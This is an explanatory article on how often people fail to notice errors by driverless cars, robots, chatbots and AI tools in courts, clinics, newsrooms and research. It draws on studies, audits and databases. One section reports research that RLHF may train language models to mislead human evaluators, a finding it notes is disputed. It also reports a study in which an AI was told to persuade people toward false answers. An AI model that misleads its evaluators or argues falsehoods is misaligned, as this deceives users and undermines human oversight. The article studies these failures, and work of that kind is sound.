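Some of the most serious complaints about driverless cars involve no collision. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about what it called a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. It had documented several cases of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones.

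If a car holds up an ambulance for five minutes without hitting anything, there is no crash to report under the Standing General Order. The error is then missing from the statistics, even though it is obvious to everyone in the ambulance. The harm is harder to see than the blockage, because a patient who does badly after a delay might have done badly anyway, and few people could trace the outcome to the car.

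The public learns about these cases mainly from emergency crews, city officials and reporters. First responders in San Francisco complained of blocked routes and slower responses (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). Similar incidents in Texas led to new rules requiring emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). San Francisco's mayor also contacted the state about Waymo cars that worsened traffic on 4 July (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists as well as disruption to emergency crews.

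These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Reporters don't hear about every incident, and a blocked fire engine in San Francisco is more likely to make the news than one in a small town. NHTSA's letter didn't help establish the frequency because it identified no companies or specific incidents (Carrier Management, 2026). Without a count of blockages and the miles driven, nobody can say whether driverless cars obstruct ambulances more often than human drivers do.

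### When people step in

People also discover errors when they step in to prevent the consequences. During testing, a safety driver often sits behind the wheel and takes over if the car is about to do something wrong. The industry calls this a disengagement, a term that also covers cases in which the software hands back control by itself. Disengagements can reveal errors that don't appear in crash records because the driver took over in time.

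Disengagement counts are a poor measure of the error rate. A nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, sometimes unnecessarily. A company that tests in heavy traffic will record more disengagements than one that tests on empty suburban roads, even with the same software. And a driver who doesn't notice an error doesn't intervene. Once the company removes the driver, it loses this source of information.

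If a human takes over just before a collision, the crash could also look like the human's. NHTSA's order therefore counts any crash in which the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

Driverless taxis can still get help from people. In an unusual situation, a Waymo car can request information from a remote worker to help it interpret its surroundings. Waymo says an outside audit found that this arrangement follows industry best practice and that the cars still count as autonomous. But Senator Markey (2026) investigated several companies and found that their policies, standards and required qualifications for remote staff vary widely. He wrote to NHTSA asking it to investigate.

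A car that stops and requests help with a confusing set of cones may be doing exactly what it should, so a request isn't necessarily an error. Bystanders can't tell whether a car solved the problem alone or with a remote worker's help, so they can't judge how much the software did. If the help works, there is no crash and the order requires no report. To assess the software's own reliability, an outsider would need to know how many requests the cars make per mile and how often a car would have gone wrong without an answer.

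### A coffee robot in a university corridor

Robots that handle objects usually fail in front of somebody. To find out how people react, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot arm in a university corridor for about three weeks, with no researcher present. Passers-by could order on a touch screen and watch the arm load a capsule, place a cup, press the button and deliver the drink. The team programmed the robot to make four kinds of mistake at random, such as leaving out the capsule or the cup, and it also made unplanned ones.

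In video of 39 completed sessions with 49 people, the robot made 43 errors, and people visibly reacted to 42 of them (98%). They laughed, talked about the error, leaned in for a closer look or, after 44% of the errors, tried to help the robot with their hands. On average they reacted about 19 seconds after the error first became recognisable, though the delay varied widely.

People often had several chances to notice the same mistake. In one session, the robot dropped a capsule on the floor, made the loading motion without it, closed the machine and brewed a cup of hot water. Of the 22 errors that the robot did not immediately correct, 14 drew further reactions as the consequences unfolded. The reactions tended to become more explicit, moving, for example, from a comment like "Oh no" to a discussion of why there would be no coffee.

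Even so, 98% is probably too high an estimate of d. The researchers identified the errors from video, so the count left out any fault that the cameras didn't capture. A reaction also doesn't prove that someone recognised an error. People smiled after 60% of the errors, but they also smiled in 62% of the sessions at moments when nothing had gone wrong. Grimaces and attempts to help were much better evidence, since neither occurred without an error.

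Some participants also mistook deliberate actions for errors, such as when the robot gripped a cup tightly or picked up two cups at once so that the drink wouldn't feel too hot. Participants caused some errors themselves by unknowingly doing the wrong thing while trying to help, and the study counted these as the robot's mistakes.

Attention may also fade as a robot becomes familiar. Someone filmed the robot in 44% of the sessions, which suggests that it was still a novelty. Of the seven people who came back, five stopped filming and three lost interest, walking away or looking at their phones while it worked. This is weak evidence because so few people returned, but a robot that people use every day may have fewer spectators than one on show for three weeks.

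We can't infer much about how reliable coffee robots are from the number of errors, because the researchers deliberately caused many of them. Stiber and colleagues also cite field observations of coffee robots in commercial use in Japan, where workers frequently ran into errors, often daily, and had to work out how to fix them. Customers who arrive after a repair may never know about the error.

### Scoring physical trials

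To measure a robot's reliability, evaluators usually give it the same task many times and count the successes. They first have to decide what counts as a success. Making coffee in the corridor took six steps, including switching on the machine and opening its lid. If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time and stops at its first mistake, it will finish the whole task in about 74% of trials (0.95⁶). If the evaluators instead give partial credit for each step completed, its average score will be about 84%. A reader who sees only the 84% may think the robot makes coffee more reliably than it does.

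Evaluators also have to decide how to treat mistakes that the robot or a bystander corrects. The coffee robot immediately recovered from 21 of its 43 errors. Someone who checked only whether a customer eventually got a drink could miss all 21, and would also credit the robot with drinks that people had helped it make. A useful trial report therefore gives the number of attempts, complete successes and human interventions.

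Physical trials are slow. Sessions with the coffee robot averaged 5.4 minutes, so 1,000 of them would take about 90 hours. Someone also has to refill the capsules and mop up spills, and a serious failure may damage the robot. By comparison, a developer can put 1,000 questions to a chatbot in minutes by running many copies at once, although checking the answers may take much longer.

A robot's true success rate is hard to estimate from a small number of trials. If a robot succeeds in 9 out of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. Ten trials each are therefore too few to tell whether that robot is better than one that succeeds 7 times. With 90 successes out of 100, the interval is 82% to 95%, and with 900 out of 1,000 it is 88% to 92%.

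A robot that succeeds in all 10 of its trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Even a 10% failure rate, which might be tolerable in a laboratory, would constantly interrupt work in a factory.

Like the rule of three, these intervals assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten attempts with the same cup, in the same place and under the same lights, are closer to one test repeated ten times than to ten different tests, so the interval understates the uncertainty about how the robot would do in an unfamiliar kitchen. Waymo's cars drove their 271.3 million miles across five metropolitan areas, which is one reason their record deserves more confidence than a short series of robot trials.

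### Edited videos and hidden operators

Most people see robots on video, where the company chooses which attempts to show. Suppose a robot succeeds at folding a shirt 30% of the time. If the company films ten attempts, it has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one success to publish. People who watch that clip can't detect the failed attempts, which were obvious to everyone in the room. Cuts can also hide a failed step within a single attempt, and speeding up the footage can make a hesitant robot look fluent.

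Remote control can hide failures more completely, because the robot's software may not be making any decisions that could fail. If a person off camera is moving the arms, the video shows what the hardware can do under human control but gives no evidence about the software. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus folding a shirt, then added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. Without that note, viewers could easily have credited the robot with the operator's skill.

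An uncut video at normal speed, with a clear statement that nobody was controlling the robot, is much better evidence. If it shows 20 successes in a row, and the company set the run's length in advance and published its only attempt, the true failure rate is probably below 14%. If the company recorded 50 runs and published the best one, the video does not support that conclusion.

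## How often do people miss AI errors in experiments?

People visibly reacted to 42 of the coffee robot's 43 errors. In experiments, people asked to find errors in AI-generated text or code typically miss between 30% and 70% of them. The comparison is rough because a dropped capsule is easier to see than a flaw in an argument. Researchers can estimate the detection probability, d, directly from the text and code experiments because they know which outputs are wrong.

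### AI help can make people worse at correcting AI

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included answering factual questions, judging whether a model was lying and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Some raters worked unaided, while others saw up to three possible answers from the language model Claude Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. At least three people rated each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

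Sonnet's suggestions barely changed overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without them and 61.7% with them. But on items that Sonnet got wrong when tested alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

This fall barely shows in overall accuracy because people with suggestions did better on the items that Sonnet got right. Out of every 1,000 items, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. Unaided groups answered 127 of those correctly, and groups with suggestions answered 71 correctly, 56 fewer. On the other 653 items, groups with suggestions gave about 48 more correct answers than unaided groups. The net loss is 8 correct answers per 1,000 items, which is the 0.8-point drop in overall accuracy.

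Overall accuracy can rise while people get worse at correcting the AI. In another condition, the model Gemini split each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A company could truthfully report that AI help made its reviewers more accurate without revealing that they corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

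Groups with AI help misjudged detailed unsafe plans more often than unaided groups did, which could matter a great deal for safety. Unaided groups judged about 10% of these plans wrongly, compared with 19% for groups with Sonnet's suggestions and 15% for groups with Gemini's help. Accuracy on safe plans rose with AI help.

People sometimes missed the right answer even when it was on the screen. In one set of items about lying, Sonnet's top-ranked answer was sometimes wrong while another of its suggestions was right. In these cases, raters who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't deferring to it. Perhaps the reasons Sonnet gave for the wrong answer were more convincing.

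These results do not prove that the help caused the change. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and can't establish that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also chose tasks that are hard for AI models, so AI errors may have been more common than in ordinary use.

The 20.6% figure is also not the probability that a rater detects an error. Raters were answering the questions themselves, not reviewing a finished answer, so they could choose correctly without noticing Sonnet's error. Sonnet's answer when tested alone could also differ from the suggestions raters saw.

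Still, the results suggest that a person who has seen an AI's suggestions is a poor independent check on that AI, so a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of errors based on the two would be too low.

### Missing steps are harder to spot than invented details

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closer to measuring d by planting errors in an AI's explanations and asking people whether they saw any. Each of 800 online workers read one moral scenario with a picture, the AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's step-by-step explanation. Some explanations were sound. In the others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

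| Explanation | Share of participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

The 15.5% are false alarms, and some of the people who reported an error in a flawed explanation were probably raising false alarms too. If 15.5% of those who missed the planted error reported one anyway, then:

share reporting an error = d + (1 − d) × 15.5%

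This gives a d of about 28% for missing steps, 60% for invented details and 63% for contradictions.

A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction because there is nothing on the page to find. AI checkers also struggle with omissions, which were the hardest errors to detect both in Litvak's test of AI peer review and for the six AI models that Park and colleagues tested. Omissions were also the most common error in the explanations those models wrote. Some participants may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to need stating, in which case the 28% figure is too low.

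People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read a sound explanation. Their average trust ratings were 3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale. People who reported the error averaged 1.99. This doesn't prove that noticing an error lowered their trust, because people who distrusted the system to begin with may have read more critically.

These figures may be too high for ordinary use, when nobody asks readers to look for errors. They may also differ for factual questions, which have clearer right answers than moral ones.

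### Fluent answers are more convincing

Confident wording can make people read less critically. Park and colleagues gave some explanations a confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious", and left others neutral. Participants reported errors in 47.0% of the neutral explanations and 40.5% of the confident ones. The tone had little effect on how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

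An AI can mislead many more people when it argues for a wrong answer than when it only states one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 psychology students answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. An AI then disputed a correct answer that the student was, on average, 95% sure of. When the AI only stated the wrong answer, 17% of students accepted it. When students could discuss the question with the AI for up to five minutes, 42% did.

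The researchers told the AI, GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. An ordinary chatbot that makes an unintentional mistake may be less convincing.

Length and references can also make an answer look better than it is. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three researchers evaluate answers from four chatbots. The evaluators tended to treat long answers with many references as good, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. One question asked about a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Gemini's answer correctly stated this but then gave a speculative list of changes. None of the evaluators reported a problem, even though they knew the study's purpose and so had reason to be alert. The study had only three evaluators and didn't measure a detection rate, so it illustrates how errors get past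 careful readers but can't show how often.

### Training on human approval

Missed errors can also affect how a model learns. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters approve wrong answers that look right, this training may reward the model for producing more of them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people missed more AI errors after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and gave 10 students ten minutes to judge each computer program. After one version of the training, which barely improved the models' accuracy, evaluators accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers about the passages, up from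 41.0%, and the students accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

This result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the 2024 study is no longer good evidence that standard training has this effect.

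The bugs were in the training, so they cast less doubt on the evaluators' results from before it. In those results, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers about the passages, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two choices. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs, so d, the share of errors they caught, was about 0.7 for programs.

### Checking takes effort

The evaluators in that study had little chance of checking everything, because they had three minutes for each passage and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. They used all the time they had, so the low detection rate wasn't simply due to laziness.

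The students could run the programs, but in a pilot they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers' set had an average of 34 tests per problem. Running a test takes little effort, but it reveals an error only if it covers a case where the program fails. If only one of 34 tests does, someone who runs three of them at random has about a 9% chance of finding the error.

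People are also more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. They may therefore do the least checking on the outputs that need it most. Shi and colleagues found that even large increases in the time raters spent did not consistently make them more accurate.

### People stop saying "I don't know"

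People who don't know the answer to a question can avoid a mistake by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people do this when AI advice is available. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

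In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

People with access to AI were much less accurate but much more confident. When no money was at stake, they got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, they rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6, again with no money at stake. Since they answered more questions but got fewer right, the advice must have led them to give some wrong answers where they would otherwise have been correct, as well as some where they would have admitted they didn't know.

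This measures missed errors only indirectly. When there is no penalty for a wrong answer, a participant who doubts the AI may still copy its answer, since "I don't know" can't be right. But participants' high confidence suggests that many believed the AI. We also can't tell from these experiments what happens when advice is usually right, when following it would often be sensible.

### What helps people catch errors

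The clearest improvement comes from telling people the correct answers. Jones and colleagues had students consult the same AI about five questions, and the AI was either right about the first four or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often students accepted that answer after a conversation:

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
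|---|---|---|
| **Students learned the correct answer each time** | 67% | 21% |
| **Students did not learn the correct answers** | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Students learned to distrust the bad adviser only if they found out it had been wrong.

In an earlier experiment, students saw the AI get four answers wrong, and 61% still accepted its answer to a fifth question, one they had felt unsure about.

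Chatbot users may never learn the correct answers, so even long use may teach them little about how often the chatbot is wrong.

People also catch more errors when they know something about the subject. In two of the experiments, students' first conversation with the AI was about a question they had felt confident about. When the AI disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 84% of the time if it was true and 57% if it was false. On the questions they felt least sure about, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones. People therefore seem to be worst at catching AI errors on the questions where they most need help.

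Small payments for accuracy helped a little in one of the experiments on film questions, where participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for AI advice slightly less often, and the share of questions they got right rose from 10% to 17%. Participants with the same payments but no AI got 33% right.

It may also help to say what kind of error to look for. Park and colleagues found that describing the possible types of error to AI checkers raised detection of missing steps from 31% to 79%, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the checker also flagged half of the sound explanations. They did not test whether people would benefit similarly, although the experts in an earlier study found more invented citation details once they had a list of error types.

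Another approach is to show people the evidence without the AI's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which raters who saw search results and evidence, but not the model's verdict, relied on the AI more appropriately. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. Both methods are meant to keep reviewers from starting with the AI's answer, but Shi and colleagues did not test either one.

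### Do experts do better?

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, who may know little about the subject and lose almost nothing by being wrong. Experts should catch more errors in their own field, but studies of doctors suggest they still miss many.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

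Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The task also involved images, so the results don't show how well radiologists would spot errors in a written report.

Doctors can have similar trouble with language models. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer from a model often failed to improve their own diagnosis or made it worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The confidence intervals are extremely wide, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

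A trial in heart care was more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists working with a language model called AMIE usually identified its hallucinations, or made-up details. Together, the cardiologists and AMIE also made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, but this observed rate excludes any they missed. If they noticed 80% of the affected responses, the true rate would be about 8%, and if they noticed half, it would be 13%.

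Results from paid raters probably overstate how often specialists miss errors in their own field. These results may be a better guide to everyday use, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

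## How do AI errors go unnoticed in courts, clinics, newsrooms and research?

Specialists at work should catch more AI errors than paid raters do, but nobody tells them there is an error to find. Whether readers notice an error depends heavily on why they are reading. An opposing lawyer reads a court filing to find fault with it, while a doctor signing an AI-written note, someone asking a chatbot about the news and a scientist reviewing a paper are usually focused on something else. Invented court cases should therefore be among the easiest AI errors to find, yet some have got past the lawyers on both sides and the judge.

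### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments. A chatbot asked for suitable ones may make up a case, complete with names, a date and a reference number. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented in a brief, as Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

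Invented cases in court filings are unusually easy to catch because the filings go straight to opposing lawyers. Few other AI outputs go directly to a trained reader with a reason to attack them. Opposing lawyers need to read the cited cases to answer the argument, and their client benefits if one turns out not to exist. Courts publish their decisions under standard reference numbers, so a quick search will usually show whether a case is real. The filing also carries the name of the person responsible.

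This incentive doesn't work for every legal error. Hicks points out that AI's mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. An opponent who notices a weak argument will probably exploit it and say nothing about where it came from.

### Fake cases in judges' orders

In Georgia, two invented cases ended up in a judge's order. In October 2023 a woman asked a court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband hadn't tried hard enough to find her before it went ahead. Her husband's lawyer cited the two cases in reply, and the trial court turned her down in an order that relied on both. The same lawyer appeared to have drafted the order. US judges often ask one side to write up their decision.

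The woman pointed out the fake cases when she applied to appeal. The Court of Appeals of Georgia granted her application on 18 July 2024 (*Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, 2024), so she had found them within about nine months of asking to reopen the case. The court set the order aside almost a year later, on 30 June 2025 (Watkins, 2025, *Shahid v. Esaam*). By then the husband's lawyer had filed another brief, in which 11 of the 15 citations were fake or irrelevant. The court suspected that AI was used but couldn't confirm it.

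In a murder case from the same state, a trial court refused Hannah Payne a new trial on 12 September 2025, in an order that a prosecutor had largely drafted with AI. The state's Supreme Court questioned the prosecutor about false citations in the order on 18 March 2026, just over six months later (Land, 2026, *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*). The justices first listed nine citations that were invented or didn't support the point they were cited for. They later identified at least two more, so even judges who were looking for false citations missed some at first.

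Opposing lawyers sometimes fail to check whether cited cases exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) describes a dispute between a divorced couple over their dog. The ex-wife's side cited a nonexistent case she had found in a Reddit article. The ex-husband's lawyer did not object, then drafted an order that cited it, and the trial court approved the order. His lawyer noticed the error only during the appeal. The appeals court let the decision stand because the ex-husband's side had written the order. It isn't clear that AI invented the case, though the ex-wife's lawyer conceded that AI tools might have supplied some of the false details she added later.

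That lawyer also told the court she had assumed someone had already vetted the citations in the official record. Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* argues that a fake case gains credibility each time it enters a legitimate document, because each reader assumes someone else has checked it. An error can therefore become harder to detect as more people read it.

This dispute was not an isolated case. According to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), the opposing lawyers in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, another California appeal, seem to have learned of the fake citations only after the court raised them. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases while preparing for the hearing, and asked the opposing lawyer why nobody had mentioned them. Berman reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained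 Hallucinated Mistake* (2026) that in June 2026 Georgia's Court of Appeals found at least one fake case in an order that a lawyer had drafted and a trial court had accepted.

Judges may have little time to check for false AI citations. A federal judge in Texas wrote that one of the country's busiest courts had "scant resources" for finding them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

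### What a count of known cases can show

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the best-known database of AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from 1,455 in May. The database doesn't show what share of these errors ordinary litigation exposes, because it includes a filing only if a court has dealt with the problem in a decision. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the full universe of fake citations is "necessarily wider".

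A fake citation has to pass through several stages before anyone can count it:

known cases = filings with fake citations × share noticed × share that a court writes about × share of those decisions that the database finds

If each of the three shares were 90%, the 2,334 known cases would imply about 3,200 filings with fake citations. If each were 50%, they would imply about 18,700. Nobody knows the real shares or how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Without that second number, even an exact count of filings with fake citations would not give an error rate.

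Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but the count can't establish that. Checking every citation in a random sample of court filings would be a better test.

The count also fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. The count would also fall if the remaining errors were harder to spot, or if courts stopped writing about them. The latest figures may still rise as more cases are discovered.

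The people in the database may not be typical of those who make these errors. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, published an analysis of 114 US cases from the database in which a lawyer's filing contained suspected AI errors. Solo practices and small firms made up 90% of the firms involved. Small firms may make more of these mistakes, perhaps because their lawyers have fewer colleagues to check a draft. Large firms may also correct more of their mistakes before a court writes about them.

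AI could make it cheaper to check a large sample of filings. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested five models on finding them. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, had a recall of 84.4%, meaning that it caught that share of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of its flags that were right), was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same excerpts, precision is:

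precision = (F1 × recall) ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = (0.55 × 0.844) ÷ (1.688 − 0.55) ≈ 41%

About six in ten of its flags would then be false alarms, which a person would have to sort out. All the models struggled with subtle errors, and those without access to commercial legal databases couldn't check everything.

Researchers can measure an AI tool's error rate directly by asking it a set of questions and checking every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that did this for leading legal research tools and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates apply only to the tools and questions tested, so they don't show how newer tools perform or how many false answers reach a court after a lawyer has read them.

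### Errors in clinical notes

Unlike a court, a clinic has no opposing side. The doctor who signs an AI-written note is best placed to notice an error, because they were in the room. The patient was too, but may never read the note. A colleague or pharmacist who reads it later can spot a dose that makes no sense. They can't spot a plausible symptom that the patient never mentioned, and an omission is even harder to notice.

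In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare AI-written notes with consultation transcripts. The clinicians found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%). They also found that the notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%).

Both figures are shares of sentences, not of patients or whole notes. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰). Errors probably cluster in some notes, which would lower that share, but it would still be far above 1.47%. The two rates can't be meaningfully added because they have different denominators.

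These clinicians were looking for errors. A doctor who signs notes between appointments will probably find fewer. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical record. If clinicians removed every harmful recommendation they noticed, they noticed at most 48 of the 115, or 42%. They may have noticed fewer, since they could have dropped some of those 48 for other reasons. The figure doesn't show how long the other 67 stayed in the record or whether any patient came to harm.

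### A right diagnosis can hide a wrong decision

Doctors could also judge an AI by whether its diagnosis turns out to be right, and Chen and colleagues tested how much this check would miss. They replayed 300 medical cases to AI systems in stages, showing only what doctors could have known at each point. The systems chose tests and treatments and decided whether to send the patient home. People with clinical backgrounds then rated the decisions in a sample of these runs. No real patient received the AI's recommendations.

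In the runs based on heart patients at a Chinese hospital, the AI often reached an acceptable final diagnosis. But 55.2% of those runs (95% interval 42.9% to 66.9%) included at least one decision that could cause moderate or severe harm, which someone checking only the final diagnosis would have missed. The strongest system tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of runs, and 35.2% of those included a potentially harmful decision. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action.

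### When clinicians disagree about what counts as an error

Many clinical decisions have no agreed right answer. In a pilot, Chen and colleagues asked 10 annotators with clinical backgrounds to judge whether the same 50 AI decisions each contained an error that needed correcting. An AI judge had already flagged all 50 as errors. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.28.

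Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often people agree than they would by chance. Ten annotators form 45 pairs. For each decision, the calculation finds the share of pairs who gave the same answer, then averages this over all the decisions. It then subtracts the agreement expected if people had answered at random, using each answer as often as the group really did:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

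A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose 70% of answers were "yes" and 30% were "no". Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A kappa of 0.28 would then mean that pairs agreed about 70% of the time (0.58 + 0.28 × 0.42), and chance alone would produce most of that agreement. These proportions are only an example, which also leaves out the annotators' option to answer "uncertain".

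Agreement was even lower on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm (0.16) and on whether it was clinically unacceptable (0.04). The choice of decisions probably lowered all three figures. The AI judge had flagged every decision, so the set had few clearly sound ones on which everyone could agree.

This disagreement makes both the error rate and the detection probability uncertain. If one doctor spots an "error" that another considers good practice, it isn't clear whether the second missed anything. For their main results, Chen and colleagues used the median of three ratings and sent the widest disagreements to a senior physician. By this standard, 84 of 150 decisions that the AI judge had flagged as errors did contain one, though a different panel might have confirmed more or fewer. A court, by contrast, can look up whether a case exists.

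### Errors in answers about the news

People usually ask a chatbot about the news because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to notice a mistake. The journalist whose article the chatbot misquotes would recognise the error at once, but never sees the answer. When a newspaper misquotes someone, every reader sees the same words, including that person, and a complaint can lead to a correction. A chatbot may give its misquotation to one reader and word the next answer differently.

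In the BBC's 2025 audit, journalists who knew the original stories found significant errors in more than half of the answers from leading chatbots, as Stokel-Walker reports in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (2026). The chatbots had altered or invented about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles. A reader could find a false quotation by searching the article for it, but would first need some reason to doubt it.

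Later in 2025, the larger EBU study found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. That figure includes problems such as poor sourcing as well as false statements, so it doesn't mean that 45% of answers got the facts wrong. The two audits used different questions and raters, so the drop from more than half to 45% is weak evidence that chatbots improved.

In both audits, journalists rather than ordinary readers questioned the chatbots, so the audits can't show what share of the errors readers would have caught, or how soon. ChatGPT still named Francis as Pope months after his death, but this shows only that an error about a very public fact can last that long.

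Auditors can calculate an error rate because they check the correct answers as well as the wrong ones. The rate applies only to the chatbots, questions and marking standard they used. AI companies have replaced their models since 2025, and people ask chatbots many things that a broadcaster wouldn't think to test. Broadcasters also compete with chatbots for readers, so it would be more convincing if an independent group repeated the audit with current models.

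### Invented references in research papers

Anyone can look up the references in a scientific paper, as with the citations in a legal brief. But a reviewer wants to know whether the research is sound, and gains little from proving that a reference doesn't exist. Checking every reference also takes time. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, an average of about 44 per paper. Looking up 44 references at a minute each would take a reviewer about three quarters of an hour.

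Many authors and reviewers evidently don't check that cited works exist. Yin found a sharp rise in references to nonexistent works after language models came into wide use, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. Moderation on preprint sites and later journal publication caught only a fraction of them. People made up or garbled references before chatbots existed, so the rise is better evidence of AI errors than any single bad reference.

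*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an analysis of papers accepted in 2025 by two leading conferences, NeurIPS (AI) and USENIX Security (computer security). About one in twenty papers contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. These references were discovered only after the review process had ended.

Accepted papers contain only the invented references that reviewers missed, not the ones that led them to reject a paper or ask for changes. The court database has the opposite bias because it includes only errors that someone caught. To find the share of invented references that routine review catches, someone would have to check every paper at submission and again after review.

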